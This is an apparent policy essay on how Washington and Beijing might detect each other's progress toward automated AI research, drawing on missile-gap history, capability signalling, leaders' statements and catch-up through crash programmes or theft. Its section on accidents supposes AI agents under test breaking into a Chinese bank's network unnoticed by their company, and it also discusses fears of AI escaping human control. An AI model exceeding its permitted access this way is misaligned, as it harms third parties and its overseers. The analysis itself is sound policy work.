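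Published figures can lead a government to overestimate or underestimate a company's progress. OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, which an analyst in Beijing could misread as a fourfold increase in staff. A company can also leave out its most revealing evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

A laboratory that starts releasing models more often may have sped up its research, or it may have cut back on testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but that by 2025 outside testing lasted between a few days and a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to competition. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own researchers might appear to slow down just as its research accelerated.

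A laboratory's silence is also hard to interpret. One that stops publishing on a promising subject may have made a breakthrough, but it may also be protecting a trade secret or have given up on the idea. If several laboratories in one country stopped publishing on the same subject at once, a foreign agency might reasonably suspect a government order, though the laboratories might all have stopped for fear of being copied.

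Intercepted messages and human sources could get a government closest to a laboratory's internal figures. Spies, whistleblowers and careless employees might reveal whether AI agents were doing the research and whether the company had an unreleased model. But a source can only pass on what people in the laboratory know or believe. A spy who accurately reported that Anthropic's staff perceived a twelvefold gain in productivity would badly mislead his government about the company's overall pace. Intercepted conversations have the same weakness, and a laboratory that suspects someone is listening can plant false ones.

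### Why progress is harder to see than a missile site

The AI Frontiers essay responds to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Such threats only make sense if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. The essay argues that neither side can do this reliably.

Its main criticism is that computing, chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them month after month as they can a missile silo. If a researcher finds a way to run each experiment with half the computing, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments with the same building, the same chips and roughly the same electricity bill.

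DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to a report quoted by AI Frontiers. American intelligence was presumably already watching Chinese AI closely, so the surprise suggests that watching hardware is not enough.

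The essay also warns that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before anyone abroad had understood the first clues. It treats a takeoff within minutes, hours or days as a serious possibility, and no intelligence agency could follow one that fast. The acceleration at Anthropic has been much slower, so an agency might have months to investigate, although the evidence could still be ambiguous after that time.

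Each government would have many laboratories to monitor. At least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models, some at several sites, and China also has many contenders. Spying on them all could make matters worse, because an agent who checks on a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods, and the country being watched cannot easily tell which the agent came to do.

CNAS also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment, so policymakers might disagree about whether a rival was close to having it, already had it, or was nowhere near. It recommends that Washington find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and important thresholds in AI capabilities.

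### What Beijing and Washington can each learn

Beijing probably finds it easier to observe its rival at present, as AI Frontiers argues. American companies publish a great deal about how they use AI in research, including how often OpenAI's agents finish a four-hour task alone and roughly how much faster Anthropic has become. Weak security may also let Beijing see more than the public does. Brundage cites RAND researchers who found that leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

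The published material gives Beijing detailed information that is hard to check. The companies decide what to disclose, and they want to impress investors. An analyst would also have to understand the caveats attached to each benchmark score. Abundant disclosure may help Beijing notice a real breakthrough early, but it also creates many more opportunities for false alarms.

Washington can learn more about Chinese models than about Chinese laboratories. Several leading Chinese companies publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so American researchers can download a model and test it as much as they like. The tests show what that model can do, but not how much of the research behind it AI agents carried out, or whether the company has a better, unreleased model. Zhipu's plan for a self-training system is some evidence of intent, but little evidence of how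 close the company is to building one.

Chinese laboratories are also harder to infiltrate than American ones, because they have close ties to a state that faces fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance. Those ties can also make it difficult for Washington to distinguish a Chinese company's private project from a state programme.

Washington's advantage is in observing hardware. American companies and their partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands account for most of the production of advanced AI chips, so their sales records are a good guide to China's supply. Those records will become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. Measuring the computing power inside China also leaves out some of what Chinese companies can use, because some of them work in data centres abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI companies had flown suitcases of hard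 drives to other countries to get around American chip controls.

### How much one sign should change a government's mind

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has automated AI research. It then sees a sudden jump in a laboratory's use of electricity. Assume that such a jump would appear in 80% of cases in which the rival had automated its research, and in 20% of cases in which it had not. This sounds like strong evidence, but consider 1,000 situations of this kind:

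- In 50, the rival has automated its research, and the jump appears in 40 of them.
- In the other 950, it has not, and the jump appears in 190 of them anyway.

The government knows only that it is in one of the 230 situations with a jump. The rival has automated its research in 40 of those, so a jump raises the probability of automation from 5% to about 17%, and roughly five out of six jumps would be false alarms.

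A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 46%, and a third would raise it to about 77%. But signs of automated research are often not independent. A decision to expand a data centre can lead to new buildings, chip purchases and higher electricity use, so seeing all three may add little to seeing one. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. An official who began at 30% would reach about 63% after the first sign, so two honest advisers could recommend opposite policies based on the same evidence.

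A leader might still attack at 17%. If sabotage were certain to work, there would be 190 needless attacks for every 40 that stopped a real project. By this crude calculation, an attack would seem worthwhile to a leader who thought missing a breakthrough was about five times as bad as attacking without cause. Leaders who believed a rival's success would end their country's independence might well think so. But an attack would be much harder to justify if attacking without cause could start a nuclear war.

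### The missile gap

The United States made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and that autumn it launched two Sputnik satellites. By December, American intelligence agencies thought the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a history of the episode from inside the CIA, describes how the estimates then went wrong.

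Soviet boasts made the problem worse. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. A panel of experts soon had reason to doubt it, because they had expected 20 to 30 more missile tests by July and only 15 had taken place by August. They concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. The official forecasts that followed were still far too high.

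| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies had observed that the Soviet Union was testing a powerful missile. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few, because the missile was cumbersome and a better one was in development. In early 1960, American intelligence had not identified a single launch site. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch responsible, warned that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would probably not help much within the next year.

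American politics helped the false estimate persist. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. President Eisenhower had better information but did not want to rebut him publicly, because that might expose secret U-2 spy plane flights. Photographs from the new Corona satellites helped settle the matter. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the declassified text in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still thought there were about 50. A memorandum from the same month in the State Department records shows that estimates within the government had ranged from "a few" to 125.

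Better observation improved the forecasts as well as the count. The September estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so the threat was real even though Washington had misidentified the weapons that posed it.

A government watching AI could repeat this mistake. It might learn that a rival had tested an automated research system, then wrongly assume that the rival was running it on every available chip. The rival might instead be short of computing power or waiting for a better version. Unlike the analysts of 1961, the government could not expect a new satellite to resolve the doubt.

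### Revealing a lead or hiding it

A country that really was ahead could try to end the uncertainty by demonstrating its capabilities. This might deter an attack, reassure allies or strengthen the country's position in negotiations. But it might also prompt the rival to steal the technology, sabotage it or spend heavily to catch up.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) studies this choice for secret military capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but if North Korea discovered which flaws in its missiles American hackers could exploit, it could fix them and make the American weapon useless. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines but kept this secret in case the Soviet Union made them harder to find. A spy ring eventually revealed it, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability it lost.

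Whether a state reveals a secret capability may depend on how easily it could replace the capability and how easily the other side could counter it. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Washington revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, because it had other ways to listen and the Soviet forces would be slow to change their procedures. According to East German intelligence, the United States also had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed those weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had more reason to keep the programme secret. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, likewise finds that states are more likely to signal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary could respond.

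Automated AI research has features of both groups. Like the tank, it would keep working after a rival found out about it. But its methods might be easy to copy once known, and any software flaws it had discovered in the rival's systems would become useless once the rival fixed them. A state with such a system would therefore have good reason to show some results while hiding how it got them.

The United States tried this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked while allegedly feeding it false details about how. As late as 1988, the CIA saw no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly recommends revealing an ability while withholding the crucial technical data. An AI laboratory could publish a scientific result that outsiders could check, but withhold the model that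 produced it. This would prove that the result was real, but not how much of the work the AI had done.

Displays can give a false impression of strength. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships carried superior missiles inside their hulls. Public AI models could mislead in the same way if one country released nearly everything it had and the other kept its best systems private.

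Statements alone are even less useful. A country that is behind has a reason to claim it is ahead, as Khrushchev did, and a country that is ahead has a reason to deny it if the truth might provoke sabotage. If a government would say the same thing whether or not it was true, its statement should not change the rival's estimate.

Washington would also struggle to send one clear message. American companies advertise their progress for commercial reasons, so the White House might issue a reassuring statement just as a company announced that its agents had reached a new milestone. Secrecy rules also leave very few officials with a full picture of the government's hidden programmes, according to Green and Long. A spokesman could sincerely deny something that another agency was doing. Chinese leaders have more control over what their companies say, but that gives Washington more reason to suspect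 that a modest announcement is an official deception.

### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

In a RAND collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, unclear period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend, or what would provoke them. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive will assume the worst and respond, and its response then frightens the rival. Kreps points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples of what deep uncertainty can lead to.

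She concludes that faster progress could make the world safer, provided that governments can observe it. Faster progress would shorten the uncertain period, and AGI might help leaders predict how a rival would interpret sanctions, a blockade or a military exercise. She does not expect countries to share one system, but governments and companies could run separate simulations with common formats and assumptions, so that they at least agreed about the likely consequences of a move.

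Brundage thinks speed is the problem. Competition encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and leaves leaders less time to understand what they are seeing. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence, build military contacts and agree on ways to reassure each other, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike at once, even with incomplete information.

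Some of Brundage's forecasts were wrong. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still needed help with most tasks that involved writing code for serving models. His argument depends on capabilities advancing faster than governments can check them and agree on what to do, not on such an early date.

The disagreement is about whether a fast race would also be transparent. Kreps assumes that governments could observe benchmark results, the scale of training and similar indicators, but she admits that a state might put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing these while its rival hid them. Anthropic's redactions are a small example of competition reducing transparency. If states also withheld information, faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty but make mistakes during it harder to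 correct. American agencies needed nearly four years to correct their estimates of the missile gap, and they had that long partly because the Soviet missile force grew slowly.

### Accidents that look like attacks

A government could also mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and the agents break into a Chinese bank's network. If Chinese investigators traced the intrusion to American servers and found hundreds of coordinated agents using unfamiliar techniques, they would probably suspect an intelligence agency. The company might not yet know what had happened, just as OpenAI did not know at first in the Hugging Face case.

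Washington would deny ordering the intrusion, but it would also deny a real covert operation. If the target were a Chinese AI laboratory instead of a bank, Beijing might think a sabotage campaign had begun. A Chinese company would find a similar accident at least as hard to explain to Washington. Chinese law requires companies to help the state, so American officials might not believe the company had acted alone. Once such accidents were common, a state could also disguise a deliberate attack as one.

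Automated defences could make the confusion more dangerous. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which AI systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can understand or stop them. The term comes from the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. In the bank example, a Chinese defensive system might block the American servers and break into them to stop the intrusion, and an American system might treat that as a new attack. By the time officials reached each other, each government would have evidence that the other had attacked its networks.

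CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the two leaders met in May 2026, proposes a standing channel for AI incidents that affect national security. Leaders could use it to ask whether an apparent signal reflected official policy, a machine error or manipulation by someone else. CSIS gives no example of a government mistaking an AI accident for an attack, so the danger is still hypothetical. The channel would depend on companies promptly reporting incidents to their own governments. In the bank example, an American official who answered Beijing's call within minutes might have nothing to say, because the company had not yet noticed that its agents were missing.

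## What leaders in Washington and Beijing say they believe

Evidence about a rival's laboratories will often be ambiguous, so leaders' responses will depend heavily on what they already believe. A president who thinks automated AI research will decide the rivalry may treat a single intelligence report as an emergency, while one who thinks AI is mainly a way to make factories more productive may ignore several such reports.

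Leaders in both countries talk publicly about two dangers: AI could escape human control, or a rival could use it to become unbeatable. Those who worry about losing control have a reason to negotiate, since a runaway AI could harm both countries, though they might also want to stop a rival they consider careless. Fear of defeat gives leaders a reason to race, and perhaps to sabotage a rival who is winning.

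### Beijing's public record

Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping control since at least September 2024. That month, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the release of a safety framework that did not rule out future AI copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. An expanded version in September 2025 added a principle of "preventing loss of control", NDTV reports. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later linked this principle to threats to human survival. The 2025 version also warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint (2026). That warning sounds much like Good's intelligence explosion, although the passage does not explain what would cause the leap.

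Party publications have paid at least as much attention to the opportunity. In May 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal, published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu 2026), an article on the frontier of AI and the competition over it. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, relayed Xi Jinping's view that developing AI faster was a strategic question for China.

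Xi addressed both the danger of AI and the rivalry with the United States in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. He said that AI should always remain under human control, and called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Mint interprets the second remark, which did not name the United States, as criticism of American controls on chip exports.

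Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave the most detailed official account on 13 September in a magazine that the internet regulator manages. He calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" in Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He put political dangers first. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his warning that hostile forces could use fake videos, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. He also worried about foreign spies using AI to collect state secrets, and named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to China's critical infrastructure.

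Chen had military concerns too. He argued that the American military's use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran had shown a fundamental change in how wars are fought, and that a state with better algorithms for finding and identifying targets could seize the initiative on the battlefield (Dima, 2026, *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*). This claim about military advantage does not depend on AI improving itself.

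Some Americans seem to have read Chen's article differently. The Los Angeles Times summarised it as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule, and an unnamed American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. But the sentence on political security that Business Standard quotes is about China's adversaries abusing AI, not AI acting on its own. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks Beijing approaches AI safety in an adversarial way. If he is right, Americans who see Chen as a potential partner against runaway AI could badly misjudge what Beijing wants from talks.

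Chen did not mention the calls from American companies to slow down, but other Chinese institutions responded to them directly. On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay arguing that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook for containing China, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). The newspaper had some basis for its suspicion, because Amodei had also used the essay to ask Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on Chinese companies that copy American models. On 14 September, the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese diplomats sounded more worried at the United Nations that month. Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to be careful with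 military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

Chinese laboratories were meanwhile working on AI systems that can improve themselves, the technology that had frightened some Americans. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on such systems. He called this the "Touch High Project" and promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. But Mint reported that some engineers at other top Chinese laboratories thought existential danger was remote, partly because they believed they were still months or more behind the Americans.

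### The *Qiushi* warning

On 16 November, the Chinese journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language about existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet.

Readers disagree about how much the article matters. Sheehan's observation is important because the journal has more authority than an ordinary newspaper. But some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is also looser than the English one. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a burst of intelligence, which need not involve AI improving itself.

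The internet regulator had described AI leaping ahead and competing with humans for control more than a year earlier, so the article was new mainly in where it appeared. The same journal had published Yu's case for developing AI faster only six months before, which makes one article weak evidence that Beijing has changed its mind. Stronger evidence would be Xi repeating the warning, or the government restricting research on self-improving AI at companies such as Zhipu.

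Ten days later, Fu Xiaoqiang emphasised different dangers on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Fu runs the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the intelligence services. He wrote that technology was advancing faster than institutions. The examples of this in Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) are deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms. Fu wanted a national network that would use AI to detect threats as they arose. He also said that security competition was shifting from equipment to algorithms, and accused unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain their adversaries.

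Reports of these statements contain a lot about runaway AI, foreign enemies and dependence on foreign technology, but no claim by a Chinese leader that the first country to automate AI research would win permanently. Beijing may believe this anyway, but the belief is easier to find in American statements.

### Washington's public record

Official American interest in racing goes back at least to 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that the idea of a race with China had taken hold in the United States. The commission can only advise Congress, but Beijing could reasonably find the comparison alarming, because it implies a huge national effort to get a decisive technology before an enemy does.

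By 2026 Congress also had an opposite proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, advised Senator Bernie Sanders on it. Connor Leahy, who directs the group's American operations, thinks recursive self-improvement is the most likely point of no return. He wants the United States and China to monitor each other and ensure that neither pursues it.

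Trump's statements have mostly been about winning. On 14 September 2026 he wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is the closest either leader has come in public to saying that AI will decide the rivalry, but he did not explain how it would do so or mention automated research. He also claimed that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that the only protection anyone needed from runaway AI was a strong and smart president. The same week he called growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax". Taken literally, his posts express great confidence in AI's value and very little fear of losing control of it.

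The Trump administration is divided. According to the Los Angeles Times, powerful new models frightened some officials over the summer, and they came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. But Trump repeatedly rejected calls to slow development, arguing that regulation could help China gain ground. His advisers also disagreed about whether to negotiate with Beijing, and top officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

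On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology itself did not change. Outside the administration, the term still has its stricter meaning, so a careless translation of an American document could lead Beijing to think Washington already has superintelligence.

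Trump also used the new name for the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of keeping the United States in the lead. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, it must also review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents.

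Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". In remarks reported in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he argued that coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, while being first would make it easier to deal with them. On this view, a Chinese lead would be dangerous even if China had not yet used it to build a weapon. Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to judge whether such a lead existed. Because his job is to keep the country ahead, he may find it hard to weigh evidence about China calmly, particularly if a false alarm would embarrass him less than a missed breakthrough.

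Trump's stated position on working with China changed within weeks. On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. After meeting him in Shenzhen in November, he announced that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". His remark about superintelligence that "it may be too super", which jacquesthibs used as a title, also suggests more concern than his September posts. He may have changed his mind, or he may say what suits the occasion. Either way, an analyst in Beijing should be cautious about using any one of these statements to predict how he would respond to a crisis.

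American companies have encouraged the idea that falling behind is dangerous. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September, "You cannot do safety from second place." Amodei has said that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. The companies may well believe this, but the idea also helps them argue against rules that would slow them down more than their Chinese competitors.

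On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead over China how big a lead was enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks American anxiety about China depends more on a sense of threat than on test scores, and that people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements or assume some hidden advantage will soon let China catch up. If she is right, Washington might treat a Chinese announcement about automated research as an emergency even if American laboratories were still well ahead.

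### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Americans who describe an AI race usually assume that China is racing too. CNAS, a think tank, examined this assumption by considering four interpretations of Chinese policy. It found that none was enough on its own and that China's approach may be a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but the Chinese AI community does not organize its work around AGI as Silicon Valley does, and may never do so.

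The strongest evidence that China has other priorities is its national AI plan, "AI Plus", which aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar, says in *China's AI Strategy* that China prefers specialised systems that produce practical returns. By contrast, he sees America's search for the moment when machines surpass people as almost religious, and he expects the American AI bubble to burst. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

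But the science section of "AI Plus" includes automated research and engineering, so a laboratory trying to automate its own work could fit easily within the plan. In her introduction to Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies agrees that Chinese leaders have so far preferred practical uses of AI. She also thinks Xi's faith that AI can solve the country's problems is as messianic as the American pursuit of superintelligence.

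Zhipu and other Chinese companies have gone further than the plan and say openly that they are pursuing AGI. When Anthropic released Mythos, which can find software flaws automatically, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, and Zhipu claimed to have done so in August. American officials also say that groups linked to China have tried to steal or replicate leading American models. They take this as a sign that Beijing wants the same capabilities, but Beijing would also have reason to copy the models if it only wanted good ones for its factories and hospitals.

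Xi's view of superintelligence may matter less than it seems, because a company can automate AI research to save money without caring about AGI. The five-stage road map by researchers from ByteDance and other institutions argues that automation could shorten development and reduce the cost of labour and computing, according to CNA. Those savings are attractive to companies that are short of chips. A Chinese laboratory could therefore automate enough research to alarm Washington even if Xi has no interest in superintelligence.

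### Following instead of winning

The political scientist Karl Mueller has suggested that Beijing might let the United States develop AGI first and then make better use of it. That approach would fit the "AI Plus" plan well. If Chinese leaders think the main benefits come from using AI throughout the economy, they can let American companies pay for the expensive early research. Sabotage would then make little sense, because it would risk a war to delay a technology that China hoped to copy.

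This strategy depends on three assumptions:

- China can catch up before the United States turns its lead into overwhelming power.
- Enough of the technology reaches China through published research, open models or copying.
- China can use the technology widely once it has it.

Chinese leaders have some reason to accept the first assumption. A country that automates AI research later also speeds up, and nuclear weapons make it hard for the country ahead to exploit its lead in the meantime. The second assumption is weaker, because American laboratories now keep some of their best models for their own researchers. The third conflicts with China's shortage of chips, because China would need a great many chips to run advanced AI across its economy.

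Beijing could therefore be content to follow for years and then suddenly change its mind. If the United States cut off China's access to chips and models, or if Chinese leaders came to believe that American progress had become self-reinforcing, following would look much less promising. American policies meant to preserve a lead could give Beijing a new reason to attack.

Washington seems less willing than Beijing to come second. In their remarks, Trump, Clayton and Heck all treat coming second as dangerous in itself. But CNAS recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which is in effect a plan for the United States to follow fast. A president with such a plan would have an alternative to attacking a Chinese laboratory, though he might not trust it to work in time.

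### What leaders may privately believe

All of these speakers had audiences to persuade. Chen was writing for Chinese officials, and his ministry would probably gain influence from the comprehensive system of risk controls he proposed. Trump was speaking to voters and companies when data centres had become unpopular. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The only direct claim about private Chinese thinking comes from one unnamed American official, who did not say how they knew.

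The same statement can also fit different beliefs. Trump might refuse to slow down because he thinks the danger is imaginary, or because he thinks it is real but would rather face it with an American system than a Chinese one. Xi's insistence on human control might reflect real fear, or it might be a sensible thing to say when the other side is ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind, and that it is closely watching incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Daniel Remler of CNAS accepts that the Party would not want an AI it could not control, but he calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants to negotiate about it, especially from a position of weakness.

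Actions that require sacrifice are usually better evidence of leaders' beliefs than speeches, but they can be ambiguous too. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that objections to such sales depend on superintelligence being close, so his decision might show he did not expect it soon. He might also have wanted the revenue, or thought the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. The decision came before the reports of faster research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he may think differently now.

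Neither leader has publicly indicated what he would do if he learned that the other country had automated AI research. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. That suggests American officials have not decided this, though an outside think tank might not know if they had.

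## Catching up through state programmes, theft and copying

A government that fears a rival's automated research can try to catch up instead of attacking. It can concentrate its own resources, steal the rival's models and methods, or train its own models on the answers the rival's models give. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls this the "fast-follow problem". If rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, a lead is worth less and should frighten the other country less.

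### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union caught up with the United States on the atomic bomb through a crash programme and espionage. Its nuclear project was small during the Second World War. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put the project under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, and gave it first claim on scientists, materials and prison labour.

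By then spies had supplied much of the American design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb to a Soviet courier that June. Soviet physicists had ideas for a lighter and more powerful weapon, which they tested in 1951, but Beria wanted to copy the American one first because he knew it worked. The Soviet Union tested the copy on 29 August 1949.

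Even with a stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union had to find and mine uranium and make its own plutonium. Its first reactor for making plutonium in quantity started up only in June 1948. The crash programme took four years, about a year longer than the Manhattan Project. The historian David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that spying saved two or three years.

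American officials expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might need twenty years. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still called mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. A decade later, American agencies made the opposite mistake and greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force.

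Compute is the nearest equivalent to plutonium in AI, and a follower also has to buy or build it. But AI models go out of date much faster than bombs. A bomb built in 1949 to a design from 1945 could still destroy a city, whereas a four-year-old AI model would be nearly useless against a current one. A country that copied its rival's model would have to keep copying, or learn to make the next one itself.

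### What a crash programme could deliver

A state can redistribute existing chips and people within a few months, but new power stations and chip factories take years to build. Suppose that five laboratories each hold a fifth of a country's research chips. If the government gave all the chips to one laboratory, that laboratory would have five times as much compute, but the other four would have to stop their experiments, one of which might have led to a better method. The chosen laboratory would also need time to adapt its software to unfamiliar hardware and to absorb staff from its former competitors.

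The best-known American proposal is a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. It was the first of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 32 recommendations in 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Working through contracts would be much less drastic than the original Manhattan Project, which built secret towns and its own factories.

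Federal programmes since then have been more modest. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that AI could speed up scientific research. In the order, he compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Neither the mission nor the Super Intelligence Force put the leading AI companies under state control.

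A president who wanted to go further might use the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the Act lets the government control the distribution of supplies and services and compel companies to accept national defence contracts. A government project that took most of the available compute could in effect stop anyone else from training a leading model, without nationalising any company. But it is disputed whether a president could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts, and a long legal fight could use up the months the programme was supposed to save.

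Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington does, and a longer record of directing this industry. In 2022 it began a national project to build computing hubs in the country's west, where electricity is cheaper, and in 2024 it set up a third state chip fund, worth about US$47 billion. Its influence has not always helped. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that repeated technical failures had delayed the model.

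Chinese chips may improve enough to make a crash programme more useful. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can handle long training runs. He also says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which Beijing could not simply hand to a national project. If American restrictions cut off all of Moonshot's foreign compute, its major releases could come a year or more apart instead of every six months, according to Reuters' sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

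A crash programme would therefore probably help Washington more than Beijing. If a Chinese laboratory automated its research first, the American government would have far more chips to pool. Pooling would help less if the Chinese laboratory's advantage came from a method the Americans did not understand, because they might use the compute on the wrong experiments.

### Stealing weights and methods

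Stealing a model's weights would be the fastest way to catch up. Zhipu designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief with suitable chips and software could have a model of that size running within days or weeks. If the model could do AI research, the thief would have automated researchers too.

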